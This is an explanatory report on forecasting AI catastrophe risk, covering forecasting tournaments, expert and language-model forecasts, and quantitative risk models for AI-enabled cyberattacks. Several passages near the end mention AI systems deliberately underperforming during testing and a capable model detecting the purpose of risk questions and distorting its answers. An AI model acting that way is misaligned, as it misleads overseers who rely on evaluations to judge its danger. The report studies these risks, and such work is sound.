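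However, careful reasoners can continue to disagree widely. Suppose one person puts extinction from AI at 0.38% and another at 3%, and both read an argument that they consider twice as likely to be convincing if the danger is real as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, their estimates rise to 0.76% and 5.8%, and the ratio between them hardly changes. Because the shared evidence moves both estimates in the same direction, to converge they would have to treat each other's opinions as evidence, or discover that one of them knew something the other did not.

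The format may have made this harder. In comments on FRI's announcement, several participants said they had argued through written threads and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply. One said they had felt no connection with their team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

According to another comment, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common. The experts' median may therefore reflect who joined and stayed more than what specialists in general believe. Asking for percentages may also have raised the estimates, as it may have done in FRI's survey of the public.

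### Checking 38 answers

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), FRI scored forecasts on the first 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

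Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
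| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But faster-than-expected AI progress alone could explain all four. In that case they count as roughly one result, which favours the experts' probabilities by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology,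 which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the current trend.

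FRI looked for a relationship between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, but the correlations were all close to zero. A weak relationship could still exist, because even with all 169 participants a correlation would have to be about 0.15 to reach statistical significance. But these data don't support dismissing either group's extinction estimates because of its short-run accuracy.

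Later evidence on AI is consistent with the first results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. This is a good reason to prefer the experts on the speed of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to prefer them on extinction, which also depends on what happens once AI is very capable.

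### Scoring people on one another's forecasts

Intersubjective accuracy is skill at predicting other people's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes measuring it through reciprocal scoring. An organiser randomly assigns highly accurate forecasters to two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams get their scores within days, even if the question is about the year 2100.

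Each team knows that the other is trying to predict its answer. If the teams cannot communicate and both take the question seriously, evidence about the question should be the best guide to the other team's answer. Two teams could also score well by colluding or by both choosing an obvious number such as 50%, so the organiser needs rules that make those strategies impractical.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose outcomes could be checked. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and scored others on what actually happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group.

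That test can't show that the method works for extinction, because a team can get a perfect score by predicting a mistake that both teams make. Suppose two teams assess the hypothetical laboratory and both overlook the worker who carries the virus home. Each correctly predicts that the other will estimate 2 outbreaks per million years, although the estimate that includes the worker is 62. A team member who notices the omission but doubts that the other team will gets a better score by answering 2. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore call intersubjective measures a "silver standard" and imperfect proxies. They would trust such measures only where the measures reduce noise or bias, or predict real outcomes.

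In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This could happen even if the lower estimates were no more accurate, because people may assume that others think as they do. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Suppose the median forecast of extinction risk is 1%, and two people each assume that everyone agrees with them. One who believes 0.01% is wrong about the median by about one percentage point, while one who believes 20% is wrong by 19. The second person gets a much worse score for predicting others' views, whichever of them is right about extinction.

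### Slow and rapid AI progress

In November 2025 FRI introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth survey, from May and June 2026. FRI asked respondents about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and described two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

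| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

These are the experts' medians. FRI describes the increase from slow to rapid progress as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The table works like a small logic tree. If slow and rapid progress were the only branches, the 2% for 2050 would correspond to a weight of about one in four on rapid progress. For a reader who trusts these experts completely but is sure that progress will be rapid, the relevant estimate is therefore 5%, not 2%.

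AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, compared with 5% in LEAP. This difference may not mean that experts in general became less worried, because different people answered differently worded questions. If the difference comes mostly from who answered, recruitment affected the estimate more than the tournament's four months of debate did.

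LEAP also asked about harm on a scale that is easier to check. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups put the chance of such an event happening by 2031, if it happens, at one in four. Together these figures imply a chance of about 16–18% by 2031, so the forecasts will take several years to test.

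### Where the disagreement lies

Little of the disagreement about AI seems to be about near-term facts. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the working paper quoted under FRI's announcement. Superforecasters in LEAP were slightly more worried than experts about an event that kills 50 people, while the 2022 superforecasters were far less worried than experts about extinction. This suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about whether harm from AI would grow until it killed a large part of humanity.

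The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) examined the disagreement in a follow-up with 22 people. The concerned participants put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, a ratio of about 170. If the concerned group were certain of rapid progress and the sceptics certain of slow progress, the LEAP results would explain a factor of about 5 and leave a factor of more than 30 unexplained. The comparison is rough because it combines different people's answers to different questions, but the speed of progress would have to affect the risk far more than LEAP's experts think it does to explain the whole gap.

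Most of the disagreement therefore appears to be model uncertainty. The two sides have different accounts of how very capable AI would affect the world. For example, some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before 10% of humanity could die, and others did not. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of nuclear and biological risk, perhaps because they shared a general assumption about how easily societies recover from shocks.

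Scenario uncertainty also contributes. LEAP's forecasters disagreed about whether AI is now part of every route to catastrophe or whether war and disease remain substantial risks without it, which affects how much of the total risk they attribute to AI. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

The 22 participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that will be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. For example, someone who puts the risk at 20% might think a certain warning sign has a 30% chance of appearing, and would raise their estimate to 34% if it did and lower it to 14% if it did not. Their average estimate afterwards is still 20%, as it should be, but they expect it to move up or down by 8.4 percentage points on average. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% and raises their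 estimate tenfold would reach only 1.2%. One question is therefore unlikely to bring the two sides' estimates close together, though a series of them might.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts of when AI will match humans at most valuable work. People with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reached very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to state whether they disagree about facts, models or values, which a table of medians doesn't show.

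### Forecasts by language models

In September 2026 FRI launched a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by AI, described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) uses the four models with the highest scores on an index of AI capability, with no more than one from each model family. At the launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), AIRO runs every week. Each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows the median of the four:

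| By | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months after the forecast | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The models' estimates of AI risk for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times those of LEAP's experts. Individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. Together, the 12-month and 2030 forecasts imply that the average yearly risk from AI is about 14 times as high after the first year as during it. Rapid progress could cause such an increase, but the models may also be inconsistent about tiny probabilities, as people often are.

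FRI's case for taking these forecasts seriously starts with ForecastBench, its test of forecasting on questions that soon have answers. Some questions are about data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. FRI warned that it had last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and was relying on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

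Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that comparison worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It also notes that an older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so some systems may be copying the market. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable. They are somewhat weaker now, because AI systems have since matched or beaten top human forecasters in the Metaculus Cup as well, a competition Alexander (2026) cites in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

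More seriously, success on such questions may not carry over to AIRO's. Alexander points out that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which AIRO also asks, when FRI tested them about a year earlier. For example, the AIRO models' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when it was conditioned on faster progress over the next six months than they had forecast. Alexander also says that the best human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI itself. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year, which are a famous set of open problems in mathematics. ForecastBench's short-term questions also can't show whether a model's estimate of 0.01% should have been 0.001%.

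The four models are not four independent experts either, because two come from OpenAI, two come from Anthropic, and all can read the same published forecasts, including LEAP's. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the four would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters.

AIRO's forecasts can be partly tested, however, because they also cover smaller losses from epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their users' intentions. These losses happen often enough to count. If the models are badly wrong about how often AI causes a thousand deaths, readers should place less trust in their estimates of how often it causes a billion. Even if the models are right about a thousand deaths, extrapolating to a billion still depends on the kind of model experts disagree about.

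### Whether to publish a single number

In the autumn of 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on social media that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The post drew wide attention and started an argument about whether experts should publish such estimates.

Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that the public reads more into an expert's probability than the expert may mean. Most probabilities that people meet, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from a well-understood procedure, so people assume that the expert's number does too. Valentine compares this with a financial adviser who tells a client that the chance of losing everything is 0.05% and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even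 if the guess had been sincere.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that exchanging these numbers is a good way to start a serious discussion. He quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford also recalls a computer company whose planners carefully forecast demand for computing power but never asked whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops, so even a correct forecast would not have been enough for them to decide what to build.

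Publishing numbers reveals disagreement that words can hide. The concerned and sceptical participants in FRI's follow-up could both have said that there was "a small but serious chance" of catastrophe, and nobody would have known that their estimates differed by a factor of 170. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger argued that numbers also let researchers track how beliefs change over the years. Valentine accepts that the alternatives have drawbacks: vague words leave out the size of the estimate, a survey median is not the speaker's own view, and a refusal to answer conveys almost nothing.

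Numerical estimates also help people decide what is worth doing. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says he is very unsure how large the risk is, but reasons that reducing it by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. This calculation is the same whether the risk is 5% or 30%, as long as a 0.1-point reduction is achievable. If the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is right, that reduction would remove five-sixths of the entire risk.

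Experts should publish an explanation with their estimates because, as Valentine says, a bare "10%" suggests a method that doesn't exist. An expert can say that the figure is a personal judgement, that others with similar knowledge say 0.1%, and which assumption accounts for most of the difference. Valentine warns that people usually drop such explanations when they quote the number. They may be less likely to drop the condition from a pair of conditional estimates, because it is part of the claim. "One per cent by 2030 if AI soon matches the best humans at everything, and less than a tenth of that if it doesn't" is hardly longer than a single number, and readers can see from it what to watch for.

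## Quantitative risk assessments of AI systems

Several groups have begun to write down the chains of events by which AI could cause a catastrophe and assign a number to each step, as engineers did for nuclear reactors. A survey answer of 5% does not show which chain of events the forecaster had in mind.

AI developers mostly test what a system can do instead, and add safeguards when a result exceeds a set level. SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a summary of one non-profit group's work, quotes a threshold from OpenAI: whether a model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Careful readers could disagree about whether a system meets this threshold, and it doesn't indicate how much harm to expect.

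Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that attaching probabilities to these arguments is difficult because high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. If 20 independent claims must all hold, each has to be 99.95% certain for the conclusion to be 99% certain.

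### Searching for hazards with PRA for AI

The likelihood ladder of Wisakanto and colleagues is part of a method they call PRA for AI, which begins with a search for hazards. Assessors work through a list of the system's aspects: its capabilities, specialist knowledge, affordances (what it can reach and act on) and the parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, they ask how the system could cause harm through competence or incompetence. For example, a coding assistant connected to a hospital's network might find a security flaw for a criminal or delete patient records by mistake.

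The assessors then trace pathways forward from the system to the harm and backward from the harm to the system, writing down their evidence, assumptions and reasoning. A workbook collects their estimates into a report card.

This search deals with scenario uncertainty more directly than the other methods described below, though a list of aspects can only prompt ideas that fit its categories. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method can guarantee safety, and they advise leaving ample room for risks that nobody has foreseen. Murray and colleagues object that the search may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. They also summarise the formula that PRA for AI suggests for the likelihood of each one:

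P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

If the three probabilities are 50%, 10% and 2%, their product is 1 in 1,000. Most of the likelihood bands are a factor of ten wide. If an assessor knows each probability only to within a factor of ten, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, so one band is too narrow for it even if one was wide enough for each input.

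Assessors also have to decide how to combine many estimates into one line of a report card. Whether keeping the highest estimate is cautious depends on what the estimates describe. If several people estimate the same pathway, keeping the highest makes the same system look more dangerous as more people take part. When their errors are independent and have an error factor of 10, the highest of five estimates will typically be about five times too high, and the highest of twenty about 13 times too high.

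When the estimates describe different pathways, keeping only the highest makes the total too low. If a system has 100 separate pathways to disaster, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, the highest estimate is 1 in 10,000 but the total is about 1 in 100. It makes more sense to average different people's estimates for each pathway, then add up those averages. The highest estimate is still useful for choosing which pathway to examine next.

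### From benchmark scores to damage

SaferAI's method produces an estimate of yearly damage, in dollars if the harm is economic. Murray and colleagues describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.
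3. Estimate these factors for a world without AI, mostly from past data. This is the baseline.
4. Match each factor to something measurable about an AI system, usually its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how the factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Fit a probability distribution to each answer and combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation.

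In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the same team (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They used tasks from Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that earned their finders a reward. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and described an AI system by the hardest task it could solve. This assumes that a system that solves one task can also solve every easier one, which is not always true of real systems.

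The experts followed the IDEA protocol. For probabilities, the analysts fitted a Beta distribution to each expert's answers, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a related curve called PERT, which has a minimum *a*, a maximum *b* and a peak at *m*. Its mean is:

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

### One ransomware model

In one of the nine models, criminal groups of about ten people extort money from companies with 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues publish the baseline in detail:

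| Factor, without AI | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

The estimated chance that an attempt succeeds is about 10%. Multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200 × 0.1, or 200 successful attacks a year, of which about 30% would end in a ransom payment.

These products of most likely values are too low because the distributions have long upper tails. A PERT curve that runs from 0 to 70 with its peak at 10 has about 5% of its probability above 40, which roughly matches the table. Its mean is 18, and using that instead of 10 raises the expected number of successful attacks from 200 to about 370. The analysts therefore fit whole distributions before multiplying.

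The figure of 10 groups comes from multiplying rough estimates. The analysts assumed that about 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from the main suppliers, and that about 200 of these are groups of the right size. They multiplied 200 by 40% for the share that attack companies of this size, then by 40% and 29% for the share that use this type of attack, which gives 9.3.

To get the low and high values, the analysts set three fractions all low or all high. This makes the range too wide if the fractions vary independently, because they will seldom all be extreme together. The analysts also kept the 700 fixed, which makes the range too narrow. Nobody can say which error is larger. A reader who knows the ransomware trade can replace any of the fractions and redo the calculation.

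The estimate of 200 attempts per year is a compromise between three figures. The time an attack takes suggests a limit of about 150, the number of past successes suggests 350, and the income a group needs to stay together suggests 400. The last two figures assume the 10% success rate, and would double to 700 and 800 if the true rate were 5%.

The evidence mostly concerns the number of successes, so a lower estimate of the success rate should be paired with a higher estimate of the number of attempts. Because the simulation draws the two factors independently, it includes combinations that fit the evidence poorly, such as many attempts with a high success rate. Dependence between the hypothetical laboratory's steps widened the range of results, but here it would narrow it.

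To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, and then revise them after a discussion. This one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to SaferAI's summary.

The experts expected more damage with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI, and much more with a hypothetical system that solved every task in both benchmarks. Their uncertainty also grew. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so the late-2025 estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on any of the exact numbers.

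Some answers were odd, such as one expert's value three times lower than the baseline and another's use of the same value for every level of AI ability. The analysts also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. This measures how experts respond to disagreement but can't show whether their ranges contain the true values.

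### Which factor drives the increase

Because the factors multiply, the analysts divide an increase in total damage among them in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's change. For example, if AI doubles the number of groups, raises attempts per group by 50%, doubles the success rate and raises the damage per attack by 20%, total damage rises 7.2-fold. The number of groups and the success rate each account for 35% of the increase, attempts for 21% and damage per attack for 9%.

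No factor was consistently the most important across the nine models, and the number of attempts was never the most important. This kind of result may be more useful than the total, because defenders would respond differently if AI mainly made attacks more likely to succeed than if it mainly attracted new attackers.

### What the final range leaves out

Murray and colleagues' simulation supports claims about expected annual damage, but they suggest that their method can also support statements such as "X% probability" of more than a given amount of damage in a year. The simulation has a single loop, which covers the experts' lack of knowledge, and no inner loop for chance. If everyone knew that a $1 billion attack had a 2% chance of happening each year, the method would report expected damage of $20 million a year with complete certainty, even though the chance of damage reaching $20 million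 in the next year would be only 2%.

Murray and colleagues mention a second loop as a possible extension. They also warn that the method probably underestimates the total when much of the risk comes from rare, enormous losses, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

Their treatment of disagreement between experts is better. In each run, the computer picks one expert and uses all of that person's answers. Suppose one expert gives two steps a 10% chance each and another gives them 40% each. Keeping each expert's answers together gives an average chance of 8.5% that both steps happen, while mixing the two experts' answers gives 6.25%. The first figure reflects the tendency of people who are optimistic about one step to often be optimistic about the next.

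Modellers can account for missing pathways by adding a "leak" term, which gives an event some chance of happening through a cause outside the model. This term resembles Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero for simplicity, so their final range does not account for scenario uncertainty.

A mistake in testing could affect every scenario at once. Testers may fail to bring out everything a system can do, or the system may deliberately underperform. Suppose there is a 10% chance that testing has missed something in this way, and that the true damage would then be 20 times the estimate. The expected damage is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 times the reported figure, in all nine models. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a mistake would outweigh every other input if analysts included it.

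They also tested their review process by planting false values for three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was checking. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who notices only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

### Splitting the problem or asking for the total

A commenter on SaferAI's summary doubted that splitting the estimate into narrow questions improves it. The commenter thought analysts would do better to describe the AI system to cybersecurity experts and ask them to estimate the total yearly damage. Experts who estimate the total can allow for effects that the model omits, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and heavy losses making companies spend more on defence. The commenter also argued that agreement on the narrow questions can hide disagreement about the model the organisers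 chose to combine them.

SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to answer. When experts give only an overall estimate, each may be imagining a different attack. SaferAI cited three studies from 1988 to 1996 in favour of splitting the estimate into smaller questions, but conceded that errors in combining the answers could cancel the benefit. It hopes to use both approaches and compare them.

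That comparison would be worthwhile because a large gap between the two answers would show that the experts were allowing for something the model lacks. One candidate is computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, since none of SaferAI's nine scenarios is about them. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes a 2025 pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. Respondents estimated the risk from worms in 2026, assuming that AI able to help moderately skilled attackers write elite attack code was widely available. Under that assumption, the median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

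There is little data for checking either approach. SaferAI has not yet compared its models with real incidents. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* concludes that the records are too incomplete to directly show a gradual increase due to AI, because many victims never report their losses and definitions of cybercrime keep changing. Large effects may be easier to see. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI systems solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think security companies would notice that rise. They also want to publish predictions before controlled trials that compare people's performance with and without AI. Those trials could test individual steps, but not the total estimate.

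### A network built around a threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that regulators or developers set a risk limit, expressed as a probability, and that exceeding it trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment. The paper estimates the probability with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link causes to effects and a table gives the chance of each effect for every combination of its causes. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but mainly to multiply the probabilities of the steps in one attack, whereas Jackson and colleagues model a wider system that includes defences.

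A small invented network shows how it works. The chance of a major incident in a year depends on whether AI can perform a difficult step and whether defences are up to date:

| AI can perform the step | Defences up to date | Chance of a major incident |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 4% |
| Yes | Yes | 1% |
| No | No | 1% |
| No | Yes | 0.2% |

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI can perform the step and an independent 60% chance that defences are up to date. Averaging the four rows with these weights gives a 1.4% chance of an incident. If a test then shows that AI can perform the step, the chance rises to 2.2%, which would exceed a limit of 2%. If an inspection also shows that defences are up to date, the chance falls to 1%.

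The network shows which evidence changed the decision and how much the decision depends on a guessed number. If the correct figure in the first row is 2%, not 4%, the chance after the test is 1.4% instead of 2.2%, and nobody would order an audit.

Larger networks need many more probabilities. An event with two yes-or-no causes needs four, but one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain a loop, such as incidents that lead companies to improve their defences, which then prevent further incidents. Analysts can represent such a loop by using a separate copy of each variable for every year, but this requires even more probabilities.

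The three methods treat the layers of uncertainty differently:

| | Parameter | Model | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA for AI | Broad bands | Written assumptions and several kinds of evidence | Systematic search for hazards |
| SaferAI | Distributions from experts, combined by simulation | One fixed structure per scenario | A few representative scenarios, with nothing added for the rest |
| Bayesian network for thresholds | Probability tables, updated with evidence | Visible causal links that others can dispute | Only the causes in the network |

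### Problems that all three methods share

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson and colleagues, September 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts. People who worked on each of the three methods helped write it.

Dependence between inputs is one of the main problems discussed in quantitative risk assessments of AI systems. A model with *n* inputs has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, so five inputs have 10 pairs and ten inputs have 45. Most models assume no correlations, even though an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Experts could be asked to estimate all 45 correlations, but their estimates would also be weak. A simpler option is to link all ten inputs to a single shared cause, such as the AI system's general skill. This needs only ten links, but it misses any correlation with another source.

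Incomplete lists of scenarios are another problem. Workshop participants thought many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk, because they add up only a fraction of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound can help a company choose between safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe.

The total from SaferAI's models may not be a lower bound, even though it leaves out some scenarios. The models assume that attackers gain AI while defences stay the same. If AI also helps defenders, the estimates for the included scenarios could be too high.

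The participants largely agreed that the field needs several models instead of one. Different decisions need different models, and averaging or comparing models shows how much the results depend on their structure. Two models may produce different estimates of yearly damage but both predict that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another. That may be enough for a company choosing between those safeguards, provided the models don't share a mistaken input.

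### Partial substitutes for validation

The AI catastrophes that worry modellers most have not happened, so analysts cannot check the models against records as they can with floods. Workshop participants proposed partial checks. One is a sensitivity test, which shows which inputs barely affect the result, so errors in them matter less. Another is to see whether the ranking of inputs by importance stays the same when different experts supply the numbers.

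Both tests can show that a model is fragile, but they can't confirm that a stable model is accurate. The laboratory's original event tree, for example, might pass both even though it leaves out an important pathway.

Controlled trials can test one part of a risk model. If experts estimate that an AI system doubles a novice's chance of completing a task, researchers can give the task to novices with and without the system. The result may not apply to criminals, who have more time and stronger motives, but it can show that the experts' estimate is far off.

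Participants also recommended recording the evidence for each assumption and the level of confidence in it, so that analysts know which ones to revisit when something changes. A new attack or a much more capable AI system would trigger an update. Fixed yearly reviews could come too late for a fast-moving technology, and in quiet periods they would waste scarce experts' time.

### Language models as simulated experts

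SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to make the estimates for the other eight cyber scenarios because human estimates were expensive. It prompted the model to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with the nine human experts on the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts often gave lower values, by up to 70%. Such differences compound, so if the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack were each 70% lower, the total damage would be 37 times lower. Overall, the human experts predicted much larger increases in damage, in some cases by more than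 a factor of ten.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this may mean little because one model produced all five sets of answers. A second round of estimates did not noticeably improve the answers. The simulated experts sometimes predicted a smaller effect from a more capable AI system, although the prompt described it as able to do everything the weaker one could.

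In two of the eight scenarios, expected damage fell when attackers gained the AI of late 2025, partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For example, if the baseline for a factor is lognormal with an error factor of 10, and the simulated experts keep the same median but reduce the error factor to 3, the mean falls by more than half. Analysts could avoid this by asking for the change in each factor and applying it to the baseline distribution.

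Other tests gave some support to the simulated experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues report that these estimates distinguished hard Cybench tasks from easy ones and changed sensibly when attackers were stronger or defences were better. The simulated experts also closely matched the trends and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts. But these tests measure consistency and agreement with people, and where no one knows the true values, both the people and the model could be wrong.

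Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the process is circular because the systems estimating AI risk have the same kind of architecture as the systems being assessed. A language model that underrates what AI can do will also underrate the risk, and a more capable one might detect the purpose of the questions and distort its answers. The same concern applies to AIRO's weekly forecasts.

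The objection is strongest when people use the model's estimate as the only evidence that a system is safe, and weaker when the model fills in hundreds of routine values and human experts check the few that could change the decision. Organisers can test simulated experts with calibration questions. Even accurate simulated experts may lack the standing that human experts have with policymakers, so Jackson and colleagues suggest combining the two.

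### What the rules require

Lawmakers have started to require risk assessments before researchers agree on how to do them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to model and estimate systemic risks from their most advanced systems using "state of the art" methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code doesn't define that term, and experts haven't agreed on what it means. One company could report broad bands and another a distribution of yearly damage, which would make their results hard to compare.

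California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks and publish their assessments and safeguards. Jackson and colleagues summarize these as risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a minimum severity but no numerical limit on probability. By contrast, American aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours. If a developer in California published a careful estimate of 1 in 1,000 a year, readers would not know whether that risk was acceptable.

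Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge them with independent information. Participants also warned that no organisation should help a developer with its model and later audit it. Developers may also need legal protection if they disclose a danger they have not yet fixed, because otherwise they have a reason to keep quiet.

Reviewers need details that developers may not be able to publish safely. A full model of a cyberattack would help defenders find the weakest step, but it could also help attackers find it. The participants favoured publishing the main findings and giving the detailed scenarios and numbers only to trusted technical bodies. The public could then see the review's conclusions, but only those bodies could change an assumption and recalculate the risk.
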